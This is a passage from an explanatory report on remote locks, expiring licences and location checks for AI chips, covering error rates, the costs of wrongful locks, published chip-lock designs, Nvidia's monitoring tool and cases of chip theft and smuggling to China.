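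Vice's *Why Tens of Thousands of Perfectly Good, Donated iPhones Are Shredded* (2019) gives two conflicting figures for the number of locked phones, 66,000 and 33,000, which are 20% and 10% of the roughly 333,500 reusable iPhones. Later that year, the recycler's founder put the number at 4,000 to 6,000 a month in iFixit's *Apple's Activation Lock Will Make It Very Difficult to Refurbish Macs*. That would be at least 48,000 a year at one recycler. The problem apparently persisted. In 2024, refurbishers told American regulators that the locked share had grown significantly each year, according to Resource Recycling (2024).

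Few of these phones seem to have been stolen. When the company checked a random sample, more than 90% had not been reported lost or stolen. Some victims never report a theft, so the true share of honest donations may be a little lower. The figure also applies only to recyclers. Thieves have little reason to put phones in a charity box, and the share of stolen phones among those sold at a street market must be much higher.

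The company could sell locked phones only for parts and scrap metal, so the lock hurt an honest recycler in the same way it is meant to hurt a thief. Refurbishers asked for a way to show that a phone had not been stolen and then have it unlocked. This would reduce the waste, but it would also give thieves a new opportunity for fraud.

Used AI servers could have the same problem. If a data-centre company goes bankrupt or sells its older machines in bulk, the buyer needs someone to transfer the permissions. The buyer would probably check this before paying, because the equipment is so expensive. But if the seller no longer exists, the buyer might find that nobody can unlock the chips.

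### When someone else gives the order

Anyone who takes over the system that controls a remote lock can also use the lock. In 2010, police in Austin, Texas, accused a 20-year-old former car-dealership worker of disabling more than 100 customers' cars and setting off their horns. The dealership used the same kind of device as USASF, and had closed the man's account when he lost his job. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that drivers missed work, lost pay and had to call tow trucks.

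About 1,100 of the dealership's customers had the remote shut-off device, according to Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, so one disgruntled person affected roughly one in eleven of them. Staff at first blamed the complaints on mechanical faults. Data-centre operators could make the same mistake because chips often fail for ordinary reasons, so an attacker who locked a few at a time might go unnoticed for a while.

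In May 2014 attackers used Apple's tool for locking lost phones to hold other people's phones to ransom. People in Australia woke to a message from "Oleg Pliss" demanding $100 to unlock their devices (Elmer-DeWitt, *The Oleg Pliss affair*, 2014). Reports from the United States soon followed. Owners who had already set a passcode could apparently get back in (WGBH, *What to do if your iPhone is hacked and remotely locked*, 2014). Nobody knows how many people the attackers locked out (Gheorghe, *Aussie Apple Users Hit by Ransomware*, 2014). The ransoms were small because a phone is cheap and its owner can manage without it for a day, whereas someone who could lock a data centre could demand far more.

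A much larger attack hit Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, on March 11, 2026. Attackers took control of the company's own system for managing its computers and phones. They used it to wipe tens of thousands of employee devices without any malicious software, according to Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it was retaliating for an American missile strike on an Iranian school.

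Estimates of the attack's scale differ widely. SOCRadar, a security company, cites public reports of about 80,000 devices wiped within hours. *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices* (McCann, 2026) reports that Handala claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems and forced Stryker to close offices in 79 countries. The claim about offices looks false, because Stryker operates in only 61 countries, according to VPNCentral's *Stryker confirms destructive cyberattack as Handala-linked incident disrupts global operations*. Stryker has not confirmed how many devices were wiped.

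The attack disrupted Stryker's orders, manufacturing and shipping, and six days later customers were still placing orders by hand through sales representatives. Stryker's medical devices kept working. Security Risk Advisors (2026) reports that many employees who used their own phones for work lost photos and other personal data. StockStory's *Stryker (NYSE:SYK) Posts Q2 CY2026 Sales In Line With Estimates* (2026) shows that the chief executive was still describing progress in the recovery at the end of July, although quarterly sales were up 9.4% from a year earlier.

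Companies want to be able to erase devices remotely partly so that a lost laptop doesn't expose their secrets. When that ability was misused at Stryker, the company probably lost far more devices in one day than it would have lost to thieves in many years. Thousands of other companies use similar systems without such a disaster, so the ability isn't a bad idea for every company. But the worst case is losing many devices at once, which is very different from a series of small mistakes. A lock on AI chips would be an obvious target for a hostile government, which might care more about shutting down its rival's data centres than about ransom.

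### Why most locks could hit lawful users

Even an accurate lock can make more wrong decisions than right ones if theft is rare. Suppose there are a million AI chips with locks and thieves steal 500 of them a year. The lock disables 95% of the stolen chips and, by mistake, 0.1% of the others:

500 × 0.95 = 475 stolen chips locked

999,500 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 other chips locked

Of about 1,475 locked chips, 1,000, or roughly two in three, belong to lawful users. This share depends heavily on how common theft is, which statisticians call a base-rate effect. To reduce it to one in ten, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.005%, or one chip in 19,000 a year.

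The example's error rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. USASF's 7,500 wrongful disablings over about seven years average just over 1,000 a year. About 64,000 of the affiliated dealer's customers bought one kind of insurance between 2017 and 2021. If USASF had roughly that many borrowers at any one time, it made about 1.6 mistakes a year per 100 borrowers, or 16 times the rate in the example. A chip maker would presumably be more careful, but it would also have to decide something harder than whether a customer had paid.

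The result changes if theft is more common. With the same accuracy, a million chips would give these figures:

| Chips stolen or diverted in a year | Correct locks | Wrong locks | Share of locks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 1,000 | 68% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 995 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 47,500 | 950 | 2% |

The middle row has the same theft rate as Dutch cars before immobilisers, about 0.5% a year. The last row is closer to what we might expect if the lock also targeted diversion. On these numbers, a lock against smuggling would wrongly disable relatively few chips for each one it correctly disabled.

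But smuggled chips are also harder to identify. A truck-theft victim can supply a list of serial numbers, whereas smugglers try to pass as ordinary customers, and some lawful customers in Malaysia or Singapore will look suspicious. Suppose the lock disables half of 50,000 diverted chips and 2% of 950,000 lawful ones. It would disable 25,000 chips correctly and 19,000 wrongly, so 43% of the disabled chips would belong to lawful users.

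### What one mistake costs

The number of mistaken locks matters less than the harm they do. The table compares the cost of a single mistake for different items. The phone figure uses the earlier hypothetical example of a $400 phone worth $100 as parts. The AI chip figure assumes that computing time rents for $2 per chip per hour.

| Item locked by mistake | Cost |
|---|---|
| Donated phone that nobody can unlock | $300 |
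| Borrower's car | $500 |
| One AI chip for a day | $48 |
| Data centre with 10,000 AI chips for a day | $480,000 |

Locking a single chip for a day loses little rent, so a lock could be worth having even if most of the times it is used are mistakes. Suppose, in the first example, that thieves would take 750 chips a year without the lock and 500 with it. At $34,000 a chip, the average price Megaspeed paid, the lock would prevent $8.5 million of theft. That is $8,500 for each of the 1,000 wrong locks, enough to cover about 177 days of lost rent. If the mistakes were scattered and the key holder corrected them within a week or two, the value of the prevented theft would far exceed the lost rent, though it would also have to cover the cost of building and running the lock.

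A faulty update or an expired certificate could disable every chip in a data centre at once, and eighteen days of such downtime a year would cancel the entire saving. An average of 1,000 wrong locks a year could come from a single outage of 10,000 chips once a decade. Training a large model usually takes many chips working together, so locking even a few can interrupt the whole job until engineers replace or work around them.

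Rent also understates the harm to people who depend on the computing. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans may pay a few dollars an hour for the chips, but a day without the system could delay treatment for many patients. Similarly, on a smaller scale, USASF's borrowers lost their way to get to work, which was worth more to them than a day's rental of an old car.

The calculation depends most on whether the key holder can reverse the lock. If the lock blew fuses inside the chip, as some proposed tamper detectors would, each mistake would destroy about $34,000 of hardware. The 1,000 wrong locks would then cost $34 million a year, four times the value of the thefts that locking helped to prevent.

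## Published designs for locking AI chips

The most detailed designs for locking AI chips use expiring licences instead of "off" commands. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that nobody can reliably send a command to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. A chip that needs a licence stops when the licence expires, so no command has to reach it.

### How an expiring licence works

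Two reports from January 2024 proposed such licences for AI chips, one by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues for RAND and the other by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the basic software it loads at startup.

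A licence in this design is a small file that names one chip, includes a licence number, and sets how much work the chip may do, measured in ticks of its internal clock. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> ticks, which would last an H100 about a week at roughly 1.7 billion a second. A regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can verify a licence but can't make one. Petrie would not let manufacturers decide who gets a licence, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer.

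The chip then follows these steps:

1. When it starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware, and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the signature is genuine, that the licence names this chip, that the allowance is reasonable, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the number so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
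4. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
5. At zero, it stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until someone supplies one.

Other versions, such as the one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), might only slow the chip down.

The chips don't need a network connection for any of these steps. The owner of an isolated data centre can email the chips' identity numbers to the regulator and manually load the licences it sends back. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also allow delivery on physical media. Honest owners can therefore keep their chips offline, and thieves can't avoid the need for a licence by doing the same.

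### What would happen to a stolen chip

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip loses the rest of its licence when the power goes off. A stolen server that had been unplugged would work again only if the thief also had unused licences for it, so a regulator would want to limit how many an owner could store.

New servers, like those on the pallets that disappeared after leaving Oakland, could be even better protected. The manufacturer could ship them without a licence, and the regulator could issue the first one after the customer confirmed delivery. A thief would never have a working machine to show a prospective buyer. A mistake at this stage would delay an installation but would not interrupt anyone's work. Cargo theft therefore seems the easiest crime for a licence to deter.

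Diversion is harder to deter because the smuggler is the registered owner and can keep applying for licences. Petrie (2024) notes that the smuggler would have to lie in each application, and a regulator could refuse further licences if an inspection found the chips missing. The lock's effectiveness would then depend on the inspections. If inspectors visited a random tenth of data centres each year and always noticed missing chips, about 73% of diverted chips would still be getting licences after three years (0.9<sup>3</sup>), by which time they would have done much of their useful work.

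Shorter licences would let a regulator act sooner after discovering a diversion, but chips already in use may not be able to accept many of them. The chip needs a record of used licences that its owner can't roll back. Petrie suggests storing it in tiny fuses that can only be blown once, and thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses and a five-year life could accept one licence every 18 days. Each restart also uses up a licence, so a chip that restarted once a week would run out in less than two years. The chip could instead send the regulator a fresh random number at each start and wait for a signed reply. That would remove the need for the record, but the chip could not start until the reply arrived.

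### Building the lock into the circuits

For Petrie's firmware design to work, the chip has to reject altered or outdated firmware, keep records that its owner can't change, have an identity that nobody can copy, and measure its own work accurately. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has at least the first two properties. The regulator and the manufacturer also have to keep their signing keys secret, because anyone with the regulator's key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone with the manufacturer's key could approve firmware that lacks the lock.

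Petrie concedes that this version would not withstand physical attacks, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat on thousands of chips. A flaw in the firmware might be a bigger problem, because it would remain on every chip whose owner did not install the fix.

The 2025 design addresses the physical weakness with thousands of small, independent locks built into the chip's circuits. Each lock controls a simple function the chip needs, such as adding numbers or passing data between parts of the chip. It generates its own random number and opens only after it receives a signed licence for that number. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them.

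The locks would take up little space on a chip. Each would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Supplying the licences would be a larger task. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips each have 1,000 locks that receive two licences a day, so the issuer would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A large computer system could handle this, but if it failed for long, all million chips could stop. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, to give people time to restore contact or carry licences in by hand.

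The design is mainly meant to withstand a secret project with about $1 billion to spend and considerable hardware expertise. It aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so it could succeed even if someone unlocked a few. Resisting a government is a more ambitious goal. Petrie notes that a government might have helped design or manufacture the chips, or might know of unpublished weaknesses in the codes.

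Whether a lock deters theft depends largely on whether the attacker pays to break it once or pays again for every chip. At $34,000 a chip, a one-off effort costing $1 billion would pay for itself after about 29,000 chips. Spread over the amount of smuggling that Epoch AI estimates, it would cost only about $600 to $3,400 for each H100's worth of computing power, which a smuggler could easily add to the price. But if unlocking each chip took $50,000 of expert work, it would never be worthwhile at the usual price, however many chips the smuggler had. Petrie's many small locks are meant to make each chip too expensive to unlock. Nobody appears to have built a chip this way, so the cost of unlocking one is unknown.

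### How accurately a chip can be located

A regulator that issues licences would catch more diversion if it knew where the chips were. The timing method described at the start must allow for ordinary network delays. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each millisecond allowed for delay in the round trip adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on how steady the network is and how close the nearest trusted server is.

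Published estimates of how accurately location verification can place a chip range from about 20 miles to the size of a country. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median error of about 60 miles. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the method can typically identify only the country, though a server very close to the chip could do much better. These estimates are compatible because the first is for the best case and the other two are for more ordinary cases.

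The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that such methods can almost always identify the right country. That seems right for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, far from China, but less certain near a border, because half the errors exceed the median of 60 miles. Even an error of 20 miles is too large to distinguish neighbouring data centres, so a chip could move from an approved company to a forbidden one across town without failing the check.

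None of these figures clearly comes from measurements on AI chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the demonstration on H100s a rudimentary prototype and gives no error range for it.

Setting up the checks would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and a worldwide network of trusted servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a much lower estimate from the same earlier study, less than $1 million for a few dozen servers over several years. Even the highest figure is less than the price of 400 chips a year.

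CSET compared timing checks with physical, postal and video inspections, inventory tools, satellite positioning and checks of which networks a chip connects to. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, says in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only timing checks and physical inspections met all of CSET's standards. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks.

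Avellar and Grunewald suggest that a regulator could pick chips at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to mail them to a nearby American embassy. A chip already in China would be hard to return in time. They rate this method's effectiveness as high, the same as for timing checks. CSET, by contrast, judged that postal inspections are not secure enough.

Avellar and Grunewald point out that the timing method can't track chips in transit or in storage, because a chip can't reply until someone installs it and connects it to a network. A licence would protect chips best during those periods. They also concede that determined smugglers could falsify the timing, and recommend placing many trusted servers near high-risk countries and keeping a register of where each chip should be.

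The check also works only if no one but the real chip can sign its replies. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key. They propose recognising chips by small physical differences instead. In small tests, their method identified previously seen chips with up to 100% accuracy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends stronger physical protection for the key, which would require new hardware.

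A licence lowers the value of a stolen chip, while a location check, like LoJack, makes the smuggler more likely to be caught. But a chip that fails a check may be in a country where American investigators have no power. Feldgoise says that the added costs "could deter some smuggling, but exactly how much is unknowable". A trial that introduced checks in some countries before others might give a rough estimate of the effect.

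### A licence that depends on location

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a proposal to put a mobile-phone radio and a lock in the same package as the AI chip. Every approved site would have its own small 5G network, run by a licensed phone company instead of the chip's owner. A regulator would regularly send the chip a challenge through this network. If the reply came back quickly enough, the chip would receive an "execution lease", a short-term permission to keep running. If the owner blocked the radio, the lease would run out and the chip would stop.

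The regulator has to set a time limit *T* that honest replies will nearly always meet. If the fastest honest reply takes *T*<sub>min</sub>, a chip could be further away than it should be by up to about

*d* = *c*<sub>f</sub> × (*T* − *T*<sub>min</sub>) / 2

without failing, where *c*<sub>f</sub> is the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second. In simulations of a specially configured 5G network, the gap between the two times was 2.6 milliseconds, so *d* comes to 260 kilometres. The simulated regulator rejected every reply from a chip whose signals travelled 300 kilometres or more by fibre. On ordinary 5G, it could do so only from 2,000 kilometres. Rajaraman and colleagues warn that the formula gives an estimate, not a guarantee. They simulated a single device on an otherwise idle network, whereas a real one might serve thousands of chips.

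The 5G design sets the time limit so that one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. An earlier design, PowerCATS, erased the chip's key after a failed check. If a regulator combined that rule with this limit and checked hourly, only about one honest chip in 6,000 would still work after a year. In the 5G design, a chip loses at most one lease period after a late reply, and the regulator investigates only if the chip fails at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If failures were independent, honest chips would trigger an investigation about once in a million sets of 1,000 checks. Hourly checks on a million honest chips would then produce about nine false alarms a year.

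Even a short stop can disrupt a large training job. In the simulations, each successful check grants one lease. With hourly checks on 10,000 chips working together, about ten legitimate chips would stop every hour. Making each lease last for several checks would reduce these stops. If a lease covered three checks, a chip would stop only after three failures in a row, which would happen about once every eleven years across all 10,000 chips. A thief would gain at most a couple of extra hours. This estimate of the failure rate again holds only if failures are independent, but chips that share a radio network would often fail together.

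### What Nvidia has deployed

The nearest thing to a chip lock in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Data-centre operators install a small program on their servers, and it reports the chips' health, configuration and workload to an Nvidia service. The program can only read data and "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations", according to Nvidia's original announcement. It isn't a lock, because Nvidia built it without the ability to switch a chip off.

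According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the tool supports three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation is available only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the tool can monitor it but can't provide signed proof of its identity. This looks like a limit of the service, not the chip, since the location demonstration on H100s relied on signed replies.

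Nvidia's location verification tool estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia has not published an error range for these estimates. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* gives no figure either, but reports that an Nvidia official described the tool's accuracy as on par with that of other internet-based services.

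On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no start date and, according to Voltgrid News, has not said which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly already had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

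Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Operators choose whether to install the tool, so the chips enrolled so far are probably not the ones most likely to be smuggled. Rajaraman and colleagues note that an operator can also disable or remove it.

The new requirement could still make smuggling harder if Nvidia compares the chips that report with the chips it has sold. A company that bought 5,000 chips but has only 3,000 reporting would have to explain the difference. This could work even if smugglers removed the program, because the missing reports would be the evidence. But chips also go missing from the reports when they break down, sit in a warehouse or change hands lawfully, so someone would have to follow up each case.

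Honest companies have a reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy chips. Someone who planned to divert chips might also install the tool, then stop reporting after the chips arrived.

### What could reach chips already sold

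The table shows how close each part is to use, and whether it could be added to chips that customers already own.

| Mechanism | Stage reached by December 2026 | What it needs | Could it protect chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 chips | A program on each server | Yes, on Hopper and later chips, if the operator installs it |
| Timing-based location check | Demonstrated on H100s | Firmware and a network of trusted servers | Yes, if the owner updates the chip |
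| Expiring licence in firmware | Published design | Firmware and someone to issue licences | Probably on H100s and later chips, if the owner updates them |
| Licence checks built into the circuits | Published design | A new chip | No |
| 5G radio and execution leases | Simulation | New chip packaging and a 5G network at each site | No |

A firmware licence is the only real lock in the table that could work on existing chips. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a first version in three months and a more robust one in six. The main obstacle now seems to be that no chip maker or government has decided to do it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) says that a lock that disables chips in forbidden places may need more extensive chip changes to be secure.

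Owners would also have to accept the update. Petrie suggests that governments could require it, or that owners who refused could lose their warranty or easy approval for future purchases. These threats might persuade a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but a smuggler who has already delivered the chips has little to lose, and the final buyer in China would not have a warranty anyway. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that adding a mechanism to existing chips depends on finding them first. An update would therefore mostly reach chips held by lawful owners, which least need a lock, though it could protect those owners from theft and make later diversion harder.

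New hardware avoids this problem, because the manufacturer can put the lock in every chip before selling it. But Aarne and colleagues estimated that hardware-based licensing would take two to four years, so a manufacturer that started now might sell its first locked chips between late 2028 and late 2030. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that new chips would take more than another year to make up most of the world's computing power.

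Until then, smugglers could use older, unlocked chips, but an AI developer that relied on them would fall further behind with each new generation of chips. A lock could therefore become more useful over time, even if it had no effect on chips already smuggled, as long as nobody broke it.

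## How AI chips are stolen and smuggled

Smugglers seem to buy, rather than steal, most of the AI chips they take to China, using companies that look like ordinary customers. Outsiders learn about the trade mainly from court papers, customs statistics and reporters who have met the dealers.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s' worth of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It combined two estimates, one based on chips that left lawful supply chains and one based on chips for sale in China.

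For the diversion estimate, researchers listed the allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, though a plea deal in one small case, Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s probably reached China. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling.

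The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the allowance for undetected smuggling. Suppose that 150,000 H100s' worth of the alleged chips really reached China. The true total is then 600,000 if investigators detected 25% of all smuggling, 1.5 million if they detected 10%, and about 190,000 if they detected 80%. Epoch AI considers all these detection rates plausible. It based its central guess of 25% partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

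The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds chips that users import without a dealer. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI assumed anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The result was equivalent to 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 from the diversion estimate. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the ranges are so wide that they could overlap even if one estimate were several times too high.

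Two earlier estimates gave similar results, but they are not independent. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk started from their figure and estimated that smugglers had moved 452,000 H100s' worth of chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI based much of its resale model on Grunewald and Fist's. If they misjudged the number of dealers or how much dealers sell, the same mistake probably affects all three estimates.

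The highest figure comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, November 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this to as many as 1.5 million chips, assuming one kilowatt per chip. The true number is probably lower, because the rest of the server and the cooling also use power. The servers in the largest American prosecution, described below, held about 80,000 chips and would have needed more than 100 megawatts, or at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million chips.

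That is still far more than Epoch AI's median, which converts to 466,000 actual chips. Part of the difference may be smuggling in 2026, which Epoch AI's estimate does not cover. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the rest of the difference.

SemiAnalysis did publish some evidence from customs records the following month, in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. This gap proves little by itself, because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first and China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export.

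Prices are better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian records imply an average price of $350,000 to $450,000 per server, about the price of an AI server and far more than that of most other servers. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. Some of this trade may have been lawful. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed those sales in December 2025, which would be worth about $2 billion at the same price.

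In October 2026, Nvidia was still calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Smuggling may be small relative to Nvidia's sales, since Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, but it isn't small relative to China's supply. On December 3, Huang acknowledged the smuggling to senators, and he conceded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The statement doesn't estimate how many chips are involved.

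### Chips taken from trucks

Cargo theft is much smaller by comparison. The $150 million of AI equipment losses that Overhaul has tracked would buy about 4,400 chips at the average price Megaspeed paid, or roughly 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate. Some companies may not report their losses, but unreported thefts would have to be roughly 100 times the tracked losses to match that estimate.

A lock has the best chance of working here, because the victim wants it used. If the manufacturer had shipped the Oakland servers without a licence, the victim's fifteen-day delay in going to the police would not have mattered.

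The thieves might still make money by selling locked servers for parts. If the parts were worth a fifth of the servers' original value, the $11.4 million Oakland shipment would sell for about $2.3 million, probably much more than it costs to hire a truck and a few people.

### The Supermicro case

The largest American prosecution so far involves servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

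The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that the defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claim that it would use them itself. The company then allegedly had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

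Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer that August. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were in China by then, so the defendants showed the auditors thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto replicas.

On October 8, 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. Sun's plea does not prove that either man is guilty or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached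 China, though Epoch AI assumes that at least half did.

A lock alone would probably have changed little at first, because nobody had lost anything and the buyer could have applied for each licence and passed it on to China. The auditors would have had no reason to refuse the licences, because they thought they had seen the servers.

Attestation might have exposed the scheme, since a replica can't produce a signed reply. The auditors would not have needed to test every machine, because even if only half the servers had been replicas, a random sample of ten would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of including none. Even without attestation, plugging in a few servers might have been enough.

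The lock would have been useful once someone became suspicious. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department stopped Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before prosecutors made the allegations public. That could keep more servers from leaving, but it did not affect those already in China. If the servers had needed a new licence every 30 days, the department could have refused to renew the licences. If the August audit had exposed the scheme, servers that left in May would have stopped working by the end of September, after about four months of use. That would probably have made buyers far less willing to pay for the next shipment.

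### Megaspeed and the missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, which denies smuggling, is weaker. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 chips in its late 2025 audit, and says it identified nearly all of them after visiting more warehouses. But Grunewald reports that Nvidia told American officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, and that two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

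If Nvidia is right that it found all the missing chips, Epoch AI's list of allegations loses about 40% of its computing power, although Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of those chips reached China. But other allegations have appeared since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, which is more chips than Epoch AI's whole list. The claim is unproven, and nobody has worked out how much those shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

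If Nvidia had been the key holder, it would probably have left Megaspeed's chips running. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," Huang told the senators. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, as was Aperia, a Singapore company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation. A system that automatically renewed licences for approved partners might have kept both companies' chips running.

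Expiring licences could still have helped to establish what happened to the missing chips. If Megaspeed had been storing them in a warehouse, it would have had no reason to request licences for them. Regular licence requests for chips that inspectors couldn't find would have strongly suggested that someone was using them elsewhere. The regulator could then have asked Megaspeed to show where the chips were before renewing any licences. This would have worked only if Megaspeed couldn't stockpile licences in advance.

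Electricity needs can also reveal smuggling. Grunewald writes that the servers in the Supermicro case reportedly went to OBON, a firm in Bangkok. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. A key holder who asked for proof of a power connection before issuing the first licence might have caught such an order without tracking any chips.

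### The resale market in China

ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* points out that smuggled chips are fairly easy to sell in China because importing them is legal there. Reporters for Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) met middlemen who connect suppliers with buyers, and repeatedly heard a Chinese saying about turning a blind eye, "open one eye and close the other." They also learned of a smuggler in the western United States who carried a chip-testing rig in his Toyota Prius.

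Many of the sales are small. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts with little-known suppliers. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They averaged $268,000 in value, roughly the price of one server. A regulator would find one missing server much harder to notice than the thousands in the Supermicro case.

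Dealers can charge a large premium over the manufacturer's price. In one deal that Epoch AI lists, about 2,000 chips sold for $103 million instead of $50 million. In another, 4,800 chips sold for $230 million instead of $180 million. Both dealers received around $50,000 a chip.

The formula for a thief's expected gain shows how reliable a lock would have to be to remove these profits. Suppose that the dealers paid the manufacturer's price, had no other costs and could sell locked chips for a fifth of the normal resale price. The less profitable deal would break even if the lock held 27% of the time, and the more profitable one if it held 64% of the time. Shipping costs and the risk of arrest would lower both figures. But a lock would also make working chips scarcer, so buyers might offer more for them, which would keep some dealers in business.

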